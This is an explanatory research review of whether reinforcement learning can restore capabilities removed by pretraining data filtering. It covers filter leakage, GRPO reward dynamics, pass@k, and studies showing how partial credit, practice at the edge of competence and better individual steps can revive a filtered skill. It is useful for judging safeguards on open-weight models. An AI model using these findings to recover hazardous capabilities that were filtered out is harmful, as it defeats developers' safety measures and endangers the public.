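# Can Reinforcement Learning Restore Capabilities Filtered Out of Pretraining Data?

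## What filtering removes and what reinforcement learning can work with

Pretraining data filtering removes documents on a chosen subject from the text a language model learns from, in the hope that the model will never acquire the subject. Developers use it mainly to keep out knowledge that could help someone do serious harm, such as the parts of biology relevant to both medicine and weapons. It matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters a developer publishes so that anyone can run and further train them. The developer cannot withdraw such a model, and a little more training usually undoes safeguards added after pretraining. A model that was never trained on the material should have much less to recover.

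Filters miss some of the text they target, and a model also learns part of a subject from related ones. Reinforcement learning, a family of training methods that make a model's successful behavior more frequent, could in principle build on this partial knowledge. It needs only tasks and a way to score the answers, such as an automatic checker. The question is whether that is enough to train a filtered model to do reliably what it now almost never does, without any documents on the missing subject.

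### Pretraining and the filter

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. In it, a language model works through a huge text corpus and learns to predict each next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes this as behavior cloning, because the model learns to imitate a fixed collection of text, much of it from the web. The result is called the base model. Later training, which teaches the model to follow instructions or to refuse certain requests, is called post-training.

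Rathi and Radford (2026) argue in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that post-training mostly brings out capabilities that pretraining has already put in place, and that removing a capability from a finished base model is extremely hard; the alternative is to keep it out from the start. They divide subjects into a forget domain, which the developer wants the model not to know, and a retain domain, which the model should still know. Their models were too small to show any truly dangerous ability, so they used medicine as the forget domain and tracked biology as the part of the retain domain closest to medicine.

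*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical document filter in detail. A language model drew up a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms from research papers on sensitive biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the corpus with no further check, and about 92% of the roughly 410 million pretraining documents fell into this group. The strict version of the filter removes all the others. The milder version passes them to a classifier, a small model that scores how likely a text is to belong to the forget domain, and removes only those that score above a chosen threshold. In the last phase of pretraining, a threshold of 0.5 removed about 2% of documents and a threshold of 0.0105 removed about 5%. Lowering the threshold removes more of the forget domain but also more harmless biology.

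The residual share is the fraction of a subject's original material that remains after filtering. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) uses the term this way for chess, filtering games that contain a check down to a residual share of 10% or 3%. If a filter catches 98% of a subject's million documents, the residual share is 2%, which is still 20,000 documents.

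### Why traces remain

That 98% is realistic for a good blocklist, though it may be too high. O'Brien and colleagues found that their blocklist had a recall of about 98%, meaning that it caught about 98% of the relevant documents in their test. But about nine in ten of those documents were either research papers from the collection that had supplied the blocklist's terms or a language model's rewrites of such papers. The web pages in the test had all been flagged by the blocklist already, so the test could not measure how many relevant web pages it misses. Relevant knowledge can also appear in lecture transcripts, news articles or exam questions, whose vocabulary may differ from that of a paper. The rewrites imitate these three forms, and the team added similar rewrites to the classifier's training data to help it recognize such texts, but the classifier never sees the documents that the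 blocklist misses.

Filters built for another purpose do much worse. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) examined a classifier that selects for text quality. The classifier removed 45% of the sentences in the sample but kept 69.3% of the sentences that other filters classed as harmful.

Passing mentions are harder to filter out. Rathi and Radford note that the English documents used to train GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, occasionally contained a short French phrase or quotation, and that researchers could still get basic French from the model by giving it suitable text to continue. A filter that works on whole documents must either discard pages of useful English to remove one sentence or let the sentence through. Filtering individual tokens eases the problem but requires labeling every token, and whether "virus" belongs to medicine or to computer security depends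 on the words around it.

Even perfect labels would leave some text that improves the filtered capability, because a classifier recognizes text *about* a subject, whereas the developer cares about text that makes a model *better* at it. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that some passages improve a capability without containing any of its knowledge, and that a classifier may miss them. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) make the same point in *DETER* about documents that survive filtering. Some of these documents teach both the forget domain and the retain domain, so stricter filtering removes more of both.

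Chess is the cleanest example because a program can identify every relevant game without error. Marosi and Antal trained models only on games without checks, then showed them the first check of a game they had not seen. Among the legal replies, these models ranked the move actually played first in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for models trained normally. Training on games without checks had taught them a good deal about choosing a reply, but they were much worse at telling legal replies from illegal ones.

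A trace is anything a model has learned of a capability from residual or related material, even if ordinary tests do not show it. A model that scores low on a test may therefore have no trace, or it may have one that rarely shows in its outputs.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is the variety behind much of the progress in mathematics and programming. A checker returns 1 if the model's answer to a problem is right and 0 if it is wrong. As Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain, the checker may compare the answer with a known solution or run a piece of code against tests, so no person has to grade anything. Training then aims at the highest average reward. One round of a widely used method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), goes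 as follows:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, say 16. They differ because the model draws each token at random, according to the probabilities it has learned.
2. The checker scores every answer.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how far the scores spread. This gives the answer's advantage: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r), where rᵢ is the score of answer i.
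4. The program adjusts the model's parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. A cap on each adjustment keeps the model from changing too abruptly.

The next round uses fresh answers from the updated model.

Suppose one of the 16 answers is right. The average score is 1/16, and the formula gives the right answer an advantage of about 3.9 and each wrong answer about −0.26. With eight right answers, the advantages are +1 and −1, so a success gets a stronger push when it is rare. If all 16 answers are wrong, every score equals the average of 0, so every advantage is 0. (In practice, the formula adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) The group contributes nothing to the update, because the scores don't distinguish one wrong answer from another. A group with 16 right answers also contributes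 nothing, as *F-GRPO* (2026) notes, but in that case the model has already mastered the problem.

Groups with no successes are common even in ordinary training. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) reports a run with groups of 16 in which nearly 45% of groups failed completely early on and about 35% still did at the end. When success is rare, the update depends on one or two lucky answers, and *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) describes the resulting signal as sparse and noisy. Part of the noise comes from the checker, which in mathematics usually evaluates only the final answer. If a model reaches the right answer through bad reasoning, training strengthens the bad reasoning too.

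Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) state in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* that training with a right-or-wrong reward cannot reinforce a behavior the model never produces. They add that partial credit can get around this, because two failed answers can then receive different scores and the model can improve step by step before it ever succeeds. For one mathematics problem, they gave credit for any of five components of the correct solution. Whoever writes such a checker must already know what the intermediate steps look like, and the model gains some of that knowledge through the reward.

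### Pass@k: how often a rare success turns up

Let p be the probability that a single answer is right. If the answers are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability that at least one succeeds is the rest:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Take a base model that solves a harmless logic puzzle once in a thousand attempts, so that p = 0.001. A group of 16 answers contains a success about 1.6% of the time, which means that roughly one group in 63 is of any use for training. Pass@128 is about 12%. It takes 693 answers to have an even chance of seeing one success. The same formula gives the following values for other starting points:

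| Chance that one answer is right (p) | Group of 16 contains a success | Pass@128 | Pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.0001 | 0.16% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 12% | 64% |
| 0.01 | 15% | 72% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 81% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A tester who tries the puzzle 16 times will almost always see 16 failures, whether p = 0 or p = 0.001. Under reinforcement learning, however, every group at p = 0 fails forever, while at p = 0.001 a group that contains a success eventually comes along. If the update raises p to 0.01, such groups become about nine times as frequent, which gives training more chances to raise p further. *I-SDPO* (2026) calculates that by p = 0.3, only about one in 300 groups of 16 attempts still fails throughout.

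Pass@k for a whole set of problems is an average, and p, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, can vary enormously between problems. A model with p = 0.001 on each of 1,000 problems has the same average single-attempt score as a model that always solves one of them and never solves the other 999. Pass@128 is about 12% for the first model and 0.1% for the second, and only the first has much for training to build on.

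Guessing can also inflate pass@k. On a four-option multiple-choice test, a model that picks at random has p = 0.25 and a 99% chance of choosing the right option at least once in 16 attempts, so a high pass@k on such a test is not evidence of knowledge. WMDP, the public benchmark whose questions serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge without containing it, is multiple-choice. Yue and colleagues consider code less vulnerable to guessing because a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck. For mathematics, they checked a sample of the model's reasoning by hand.

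Filtering lowers p for tasks in the forget domain. If p falls to one in a thousand, reinforcement learning can still find successes to reinforce, but at one in a billion, no realistic number of attempts will produce one. Predicting whether reinforcement learning can restore a filtered capability therefore requires knowing how p depends on the residual share and on related text, and how small p can be before training stalls.

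### What may be missing, and how it may return

What reinforcement learning can restore also depends on what the filter removed. If a filter removes all text about calendars, the model may lack a fact, such as that Britain skipped eleven days in September 1752, or a procedure, such as the method for finding the weekday of a given date. It may also lack the habit of combining steps. Finding the weekday of an event in 1700, for example, requires recalling the date, converting it from the old calendar to the new, applying the weekday method and checking the result.

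Filters are probably best at removing facts. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can remove precise knowledge because that knowledge comes from a small subset of documents, but that it works poorly against general tendencies, such as toxic language, which require no precise knowledge. If so, the habit of combining steps should be the hardest to filter out, because mathematics, programming and repair manuals all teach it and no developer would remove them all.

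A missing capability can return by three routes:

- **Strengthening a trace.** A stray sentence about leap years got past the filter, and the model applies the rule correctly once in a thousand answers. Training makes it do so every time.
- **Deriving the capability from related knowledge.** The model never read about weekdays but is good at division with remainders, and some of its sampled answers hit on counting in sevens. Success on easier problems can help here, by making the necessary steps more common in answers to harder ones.
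- **Supplying new data or documents.** Someone trains the model on an almanac, or pastes the relevant page into the prompt.

Using only tasks and a checker, reinforcement learning can strengthen a trace of a capability or derive the capability from what the model already knows, but it cannot supply a large collection of arbitrary facts, such as an almanac. The checker does carry some information, because somebody had to know the right answers to build it, but with a right-or-wrong reward the model learns only whether answers it has already given are correct. That is enough to find an answer like "eleven days", since the model can try every small number, but not an arbitrary ten-digit serial number, which a blind guess would match once in ten billion attempts. Procedures are more promising than arbitrary facts, because a model can often rebuild a method from its parts.

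Outside information can enter an experiment unnoticed. Zhang and colleagues survey a large body of work that uses reinforcement learning to train models to call search engines and other tools while solving a task. A filtered model that improves under such training may only have become better at looking things up. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models answered questions well when given the passage containing the answer. Teaching from a stronger model also counts as outside information.

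Strengthening and deriving are harder to tell apart because both begin with an occasional success among many failures. Only someone who knows what the pretraining data contained can tell whether that success comes from a document the filter missed or from a related subject that nobody meant to remove.

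## Does reinforcement learning add abilities that the base model lacks?

Researchers have debated this question mostly using unfiltered models and harmless tasks. Apart from a few experiments that vary the pretraining data, they compare a model before and after reinforcement learning and check whether the trained version solves anything that the original could not solve in many attempts. If it never does, repeated failure before reinforcement learning is good evidence that a capability will not come back, but developers cannot rely on that evidence if the trained version sometimes solves such problems.

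### More attempts close the gap

Yue and colleagues started the dispute in April 2025. They gave each of several models that other groups had trained with RLVR, and the original model it was trained from, up to 1,024 attempts at every problem. For mathematics, the original models were base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The mathematics tests ranged from grade-school word problems to the AIME, a hard American high-school competition. The team also tested the models on programming and questions about images.

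With one attempt per problem, the trained models won easily. As the number of attempts grew, the originals caught up and usually overtook them. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate science problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more problems than the trained one within 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model themselves and tested it along the way, both on the competition problems it was practicing and on similar ones it had not seen:

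| Training steps | Practiced problems, pass@1 | Practiced problems, pass@256 | Unseen problems, pass@1 | Unseen problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Single-attempt accuracy on the training problems more than quadrupled, while the share of problems that the model could solve in 256 attempts fell slightly. Training made the model solve some problems almost every time but left it unable to solve others that it could solve before. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, one base model solved 23 and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a stretch of about 50 programming problems, a trained model solved 20, only one of which its base model had missed.

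Lucky guesses do not explain the base models' successes after many attempts. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the rarest correct answers to the grade-school problems and found at least one sound solution from the base model for 24 of 25 problems. They also found that a base model assigned about as much probability to its trained version's solutions as to its own more typical answers, although they checked this on only two problems. They concluded that RLVR makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already produce and adds no new ones. Distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's solutions, did raise the score at every number of attempts.

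*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan et al., 2025) found a similar imbalance in a 1.5-billion-parameter model over 300 training steps. On a set of olympiad problems, the trained model solved 5 that the original had missed in 256 attempts, but missed 61 that the original had solved. Losses outnumbered gains on five of the six benchmarks.

The evidence that reinforcement learning adds few new solutions is stronger than the evidence that it loses old ones. Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, and on the unseen problems in the table, three of them matched or slightly beat the base model's 69.1%. On an easier benchmark, all six beat the base model. A bigger limitation is that the base model could already solve two thirds of these competition problems within 256 attempts, presumably because it had been trained on a great deal of mathematics. That left little room for a new ability to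 show. A filtered model may start with almost no successes.

### From no successes to all of them

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for problems that the starting model always fails. They turned Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game about routing robots through a factory, into a small programming language that could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. Each robot carries a strip of colored tape. In the main puzzles, the model must write a program that accepts a robot only if its tape contains a given sequence of colors. The prompt explains the whole language and includes a worked example.

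A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters failed all 128 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles, which puts its average success rate at no more than about 0.02%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only complete solutions made no progress, because every group of answers contained only failures.

Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit, scoring each program by the share of test tapes it handled correctly, so that better failed programs earned more reward than worse ones. With partial credit alone, the scores soon leveled off, with well under 1% of programs fully correct. But the model was now producing a few complete solutions, and the team switched back to the all-or-nothing reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more training steps, then rose sharply, and the final model solved 100% of the test puzzles. Sun and colleagues call this grokking, a term for sudden improvement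 after a long plateau.

The initial success rate of zero counted only complete solutions. The model could already write partly correct programs, and as these improved, it occasionally wrote a complete solution. Training could then reinforce these rare successes as usual.

Practice on related puzzles could also get the model past zero, but only some kinds helped. The model went on to master the target puzzles after training on puzzles about matching color patterns, but not after training on similarly difficult puzzles that treat the colors as digits of a number. Partial credit was not enough on a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, where it slightly raised the share of tests passed but the model never produced a complete solution.

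In another experiment, the team trained the model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. The model learned to combine skills it had practiced separately, such as handling a moving container and handling gravity, and solved 60–70% of the combined problems, up from almost none. It still solved almost none of the problems that required a different idea, such as special starting conditions that make the motion repeat exactly.

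Sun and colleagues' result is a clear counterexample to the view that a model must occasionally solve a problem before reinforcement learning can help, but the conditions were favorable. The prompt supplied every rule of the language, so the model had the facts it needed and lacked only a method. Partial credit was also easy to compute, because a computer can run a program against many tests. In mathematics, as Sun and colleagues note, grading intermediate steps takes a lot of resources and is hard to do at scale. If a filter has removed the facts that a method needs, even partly correct answers may be rare.

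### Small improvements multiply

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a simple account of how an ability can seem to come from nowhere. Suppose a problem takes five steps, and the model gets each one right with probability 0.3, independently of the others. It then solves the whole problem with probability

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 ≈ 0.0024,

or about once in 400 attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 0.7, the product becomes 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17, or about one in six. Each step has become a little more than twice as reliable, and the whole solution about 70 times as likely. The effect grows with the length of the chain:

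| Chance of getting each step right | All 5 steps right | All 20 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.24% | about 3 in 100 billion |
| 0.7 | 17% | 0.08% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 36% |

Wang and colleagues tested the idea on four invented or disguised systems of algebra. In one of them, each element is a group of three letters, and the model combines two elements by adding the letters in each position, counting A as 0 and wrapping from Z back to A. Combining A, C, Z with B, B, C gives B, D, B. The team trained models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families only on single operations, then tested them on chains of two to five.

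Before training, the models had failed some of these chains in all 128 attempts. Training made 22.6% of those chains reliably solvable, which Wang and colleagues define as a success rate of at least one in eight, and the average success rate on these newly solvable chains was about 60%. The product of the step probabilities also predicted success on whole chains well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. The models had practiced no chains, so they cannot have memorized solutions to them.

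The Llama and Gemma models lost accuracy on single operations they had previously mastered, while the Qwen models mostly kept theirs. Training optimizes the average score, so a large gain on weak skills can outweigh a loss on strong ones. The same mechanism could explain why the trained models in Yue and colleagues' study stopped solving some problems.

Wang and colleagues call the results new capabilities, but whether they are new depends on how many attempts the original model gets. With a success rate of 0.3⁵ on a five-step problem, it has a 27% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts and a 92% chance in 1,024, the number Yue and colleagues used for the AIME. By Yue and colleagues' standard, the original model could probably already solve it. For five steps, then, the two groups disagree mainly about how many attempts to allow. For 20 steps, the distinction between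 new and existing capabilities has little practical meaning. The original model already gets each step right 30% of the time, but it would solve the whole problem only about 3 times in 100 billion attempts, which is too rare to observe.

Recovery therefore depends on whether filtering weakens every step of a task or removes one of them. If every step is weak but present, training on single steps can restore the whole task. But if four steps succeed 95% of the time and the fifth succeeds once in a million attempts, the whole task succeeds less than once in a million attempts, and perfecting the other four steps barely helps.

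### Choosing among known strategies

The methods a model has seen also affect what it can practice. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) controlled which methods a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model saw, using arithmetic problems in a small number system with scrambled symbols. In some problems, the model must find a result, such as what you get if you start with 5, add 3 and double it. In others, it must find an unknown, such as the number that gives 16 when you add 3 and double the sum. A model can work forward from the start, which suits the first type of problem, or backward from the end, which suits the second.

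The team first trained three versions of the model on worked solutions to short problems. One version saw only forward solutions, another saw only backward solutions, and the third saw both, with the direction chosen at random for each problem. The team then trained all three with reinforcement learning on longer problems, rewarding only correct final answers.

The backward-only model rose from 39% to 96% on problems with an unknown but stayed at about 12% on problems asking for a result. The forward-only model was nearly perfect on problems asking for a result but stayed at about 11% on problems with an unknown. The model that had seen both strategies improved from 47% to 96% overall. It learned which strategy to use for each type of problem within about 40 training steps. Its accuracy in carrying out each strategy improved more slowly, and only when the training problems were harder than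 the worked examples.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues never saw a new strategy emerge. The model learned to chain separate problems together, using the answer to one in the next, only if the worked solutions had included some two-part chains. Reinforcement learning then extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. This appears to conflict with the results of Wang and colleagues, whose models managed chains after practicing only single operations. The tasks may explain the difference. A longer expression in the invented algebras repeats one operation, whereas the chained arithmetic problems require the model to solve a complete problem, keep its answer and use it in another.

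Krishnamurthy and colleagues' backward-only model did not find the forward method, even though that method is elementary. A filtered model could be in a similar position if the filter removed every document that explains a method. But one small model on an artificial task cannot show that reinforcement learning never invents a strategy, and they leave open that longer training on harder problems might produce one.

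### Formatting gains and real gains

A higher score after training does not always mean better reasoning. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activity of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as it trained on mathematics. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks this activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers can often match a feature to something recognizable, such as a line break or a unit of measurement. Du and colleagues used the same autoencoder for the original model and every stage of training, so they could follow each feature over time.

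The features that grew most were tied to arithmetic symbols, the edges of formulas and the breaks between steps. Features tied to the content of the problems, such as the things and units mentioned, tended to shrink. To test whether this mattered, the team strengthened the growing features in the original model. Its score under strict grading, which requires the right answer in the expected format, rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the trained model's 17.5%. Under lenient grading, which ignores format, the score changed much less. Most of the early improvement therefore came from putting answers in the expected format.

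Longer training had a larger effect. After a further 2,000 steps, accuracy under lenient grading had risen from 30.0% to 40.8%, a modest gain that formatting cannot explain.

Du and colleagues also examined 29 grade-school problems that a related 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterward. In these tests, the model gave one answer per problem, always choosing its most probable next token. When the team sampled 64 answers per problem from the original model, it solved all 29. This agrees with the findings of Yue and colleagues, but a single sampled answer was already right 23.5% of the time on average, so the result is little evidence about abilities that appear once in a million attempts.

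The formatting effect matters more for filtering experiments. If a filtered model's score jumps after reinforcement learning, the model may only have learned to present what it already knew. Lenient grading, or a comparison with an unfiltered model given the same training, would help to distinguish this from a new ability.

### Recalling facts and acquiring them

Much of what developers want to filter out is factual, whereas mathematics and puzzles mostly test methods. *Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reinforcement learning can also improve a model's recall of facts. The models had to answer trivia questions without writing out any reasoning, and another language model judged each answer right or wrong. The team removed every test question that covered the same fact as a training question, so the models could not memorize the test answers during training.

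All three models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, improved. On Natural Questions, a benchmark of questions that people typed into Google, a Llama model's score rose from 30% to 46%. Across three benchmarks, the average relative gain was about 27%. Larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, gained about as many points on Natural Questions as the small ones. Ordinary training on the correct answers helped much less with unseen questions.

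Yang and colleagues explain why practice on some facts improves recall of others as a general shift. In their account, the models had stored many correct answers but gave them low probability, and training moved such answers toward the top. As evidence, they sampled 128 answers to each test question before training, then counted how many of the questions the model had initially got wrong it got right afterward. Training fixed about 52% of the errors where 9 to 16 of the 128 samples had been correct, and about 84% where at least 65 had been. With 256 attempts per question, the original models nearly caught up with the trained ones.

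Training fixed 6–13% of the errors even on questions where none of the 128 samples had been correct. Training only on such questions still produced about 83% of the full improvement. Some correct answers missing from the 128 samples appeared during training, and the reward then made them more frequent.

Recalling a stored fact is different from learning a new one. Suppose a model has read that a bridge opened in 1932 but usually says 1923 when asked. Reinforcement learning on other questions might lead it to answer 1932. If the model has never read anything about the bridge, the same training cannot teach it the year.

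*Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) describes another way to tell whether a model lacks knowledge or can't retrieve it. It uses prompts that guide a model through a hierarchy of knowledge without adding facts. If such a prompt draws out an answer, the model must already have had the information.

The facts that Yang and colleagues recovered after 128 failures are harder to interpret. They acknowledge that their count measures how readily the model produces a fact and does not prove whether the model has stored it. The trained model may also have learned what kind of answer fits such questions, which would improve its guesses. Ruling this out would require facts known to be missing from the pretraining data.

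SimpleQA, a benchmark of difficult and often obscure questions, comes closest to that situation. The models answered only 4–5% of its questions correctly before training, and reinforcement learning brought no meaningful improvement. Many of the facts may have been absent, or so hard to retrieve that the models gave too few correct answers for training to reinforce. Together, the two sets of results mean that a failed quiz is weak evidence that a filtered model lacks a fact, but if the fact is missing, practice on other facts will not restore it.

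### Does any answer have a probability of exactly zero?

Wu and colleagues also give theoretical support for the skeptical case, proving that if a model gives a correct answer a probability of exactly zero, reinforcement learning on the model's own answers cannot discover it.

Real language models, however, give every possible answer some probability. A model computes a raw score z for each token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax:

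pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The exponential of any finite number is greater than zero, so every token has a positive probability. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so it is also positive. But it can be very small. An answer of 50 tokens, each with a one-in-ten chance, has a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰.

Exact zeros do occur in practice, because computers round extremely small numbers to zero and many sampling programs discard unlikely tokens to keep the text coherent. Yue and colleagues, for example, sampled only from the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. An answer that needs a token outside this set cannot appear, however many attempts the model gets. Their tests may therefore have missed some solutions to which the base models gave a small but positive probability.

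Wu and colleagues acknowledge that softmax never gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, so they use a small cutoff instead, such as one in 10,000, below which a limited number of samples will probably miss the answer. Whether training can reach a rare answer then depends on how many samples it draws. They also show that, in an idealized case with no penalty for moving away from the original model, training removes all wrong answers and keeps the correct ones in their original proportions. If two correct answers start with probabilities of 0.0002 and 0.0001, they end at two thirds and one third, and the result would be the same if both had started a million times lower. Any positive probability is therefore enough in theory, but a real training run has to sample an answer before it can reward it. Many training methods also penalize large departures from the original model, which helps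 prevent rare answers from becoming more likely.

An answer can also become more likely before the model ever samples it. The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so an update based on one problem changes its answers to others. Wang and colleagues' models never trained on a chain of operations, but they became more likely to solve one because they got better at the individual steps. Yang and colleagues' models improved on questions that never appeared in training. A model that had almost no chance of producing an answer at the start of training may therefore have a realistic chance by the time it first attempts the problem.

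This makes it very hard to show by sampling that a model truly lacks an ability. If a model fails all of n independent attempts, a tester can say with 95% confidence that its success rate is below about 3/n. After 128 failures, that limit is 2.3%, and at that rate nearly a third of all groups of 16 answers would contain a success for training to reinforce. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the tester would need about three million attempts at the same problem, all of them failures.

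## How much pretraining exposure does reinforcement learning need?

An experimenter who writes the whole pretraining corpus knows what the model has seen, whereas repeated sampling cannot show that an ability is missing. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, built such a corpus from invented arithmetic problems. They varied one problem type's share of the corpus from 0% to 10%, then gave every version of the model the same reinforcement learning. Their study is the closest public test of whether reinforcement learning can build a capability from very little pretraining exposure.

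### Zoo problems and school problems

Each problem is a short story about quantities that depend on one another. A very simple one might require finding the total number of animals in a zoo, given the number of lions and the fact that there are two more elephants than lions. That takes two arithmetic operations, while the hardest problems take 20. A program generates every problem from a diagram of its dependencies, so it can also supply each correct intermediate step.

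The program can place the same arithmetic in different contexts. Context A is about animals in zoos, and context B is about schools. In context B, the lions and elephants might become elementary schools and high schools, with the same numbers and the same two steps. The problems leave some relationships unstated, such as the fact that lions and elephants both count toward the total, so a model has to learn a few conventions for each context.

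Zhang and colleagues trained models with 100 million parameters, tiny by current standards, from scratch on 10 billion tokens. Most of the corpus consisted of zoo problems with 2 to 20 operations. School problems made up 0%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the corpus, and each had only two operations. A model could therefore learn long chains of reasoning only from the zoo problems. The school problems taught it little beyond the vocabulary and the simplest relationships.

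Reinforcement learning then used about 200,000 samples with 2 to 20 operations each, half from each context. In the tests, an answer counted as correct only if the final number and every intermediate step were right.

### A tenth of a percent failed and one percent worked

The models that had seen no school problems in pretraining, or only 0.1%, did not learn to solve them. Their rewards hardly rose during reinforcement learning, even though half of the practice problems were about schools. With 1%, the model learned to solve even the hardest school problems, although it had never seen one with more than two operations before reinforcement learning. The model with 10% also succeeded. Zhang and colleagues report a gain of up to 60% in pass@128, apparently meaning percentage points. They conclude that reinforcement learning needs some pretraining exposure to build on, but that this exposure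 can be very simple.

Two further experiments qualify this conclusion. In one, the model needed school problems in reinforcement learning as well as in pretraining. The team kept the 1% of simple school problems in pretraining and varied the share of school problems in reinforcement learning. When that share was zero or 1%, the model barely improved on school problems, however well it did on zoo problems. At 10%, pass@128 on school problems rose by more than 76 points, and larger shares added little.

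In the other experiment, school problems again made up 0.1% of the corpus, but they covered the full range from 2 to 20 operations. This time the model transferred its skill to school problems, even when reinforcement learning used only zoo problems.

| School problems in pretraining | Share of school problems in reinforcement learning | Outcome on school problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | No transfer |
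| 0.1%, two operations | 50% | No transfer |
| 1%, two operations | 0–1% | Very little transfer |
| 1%, two operations | 10% | Pass@128 up by more than 76 points |
| 1%, two operations | 50% | Transfer up to the hardest problems |
| 10%, two operations | 50% | Transfer up to the hardest problems |
| 0.1%, 2–20 operations | 0% | Substantial transfer |

Whether a 0.1% share was enough thus depended on what the examples contained. A few long school problems probably taught the model that the methods it used on zoo problems also work on school problems, so any improvement on the former could carry over to the latter. The threshold therefore lies between 0.1% and 1% only for the simplest examples.

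### When the parts are there but not the whole

Simple examples are sometimes not enough, however large their share of the pretraining data. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings. One operation moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, so that 9 wraps around to 2. The models carried out each operation almost perfectly but had never seen the two mixed. All three models failed all 64 attempts at each of 150 problems that mixed the operations in sequences of two to four steps.

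Two of the three models still scored zero after reinforcement learning, while the third, a Gemma model, reached 48%. The Gemma model may have succeeded because it could already solve some of the problems. Its training logs show that before reinforcement learning, it solved 6 of 2,000 practice problems at least once in 64 attempts. The other two models improved with reinforcement learning after a little help with mixing. One of them was first given 100 worked examples of mixed sequences, then started reinforcement learning at 6% and finished at 45%.

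Zhang and colleagues' models didn't need such help, probably because the zoo problems had already taught them to build long chains. They lacked only the link between a method they knew and a new vocabulary. A model would be in the same position if a filter removed specialist vocabulary but left the method in neighboring subjects. If the filter also removed every example of how the steps fit together, the model would be closer to Qu's.

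Qu also found that testing skills one at a time can miss traces of a skill. For some models, the only training data containing the second operation was a set of 300 mixed sequences. These models failed almost every test of that operation by itself but used it correctly in a few complete solutions. Reinforcement learning raised their success rate on mixed sequences from below 1% to between 17% and 40%.

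### Practice at the edge of what the model can do

Zhang and colleagues also held pretraining fixed and varied the difficulty of the problems used in reinforcement learning. The base model for this experiment was pretrained on problems with 2 to 10 operations, split evenly among zoo, school and film festival settings. The team then trained four copies of it, each on a different range of difficulty.

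For problems within the pretraining range, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, much as Yue and colleagues found with ordinary mathematics models. For longer problems, the result depended on which problems the model practiced on. In 128 attempts, the base model could solve some problems with 11 to 14 operations but almost none with 15 to 20. Practice on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 on both groups, and the largest gain in these experiments was 42%. The copy that practiced on problems with 17 to 20 operations made little progress because its rewards stagnated. Rewards also stagnated for the copy that practiced only on problems within the pretraining range.

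Zhang and colleagues say reinforcement learning is productive at the model's "edge of competence", on tasks the model usually fails but solves often enough to give training some successes to reinforce. They argue that researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities largely because they test tasks in different ranges of difficulty.

A model's failure on the hardest tasks in a forget domain is therefore weak evidence that it is safe. If the filter leaves any tasks in the domain that the model sometimes solves, practice on those can enable it to solve harder ones, as it did when the model's limit rose from 14 operations to 20.

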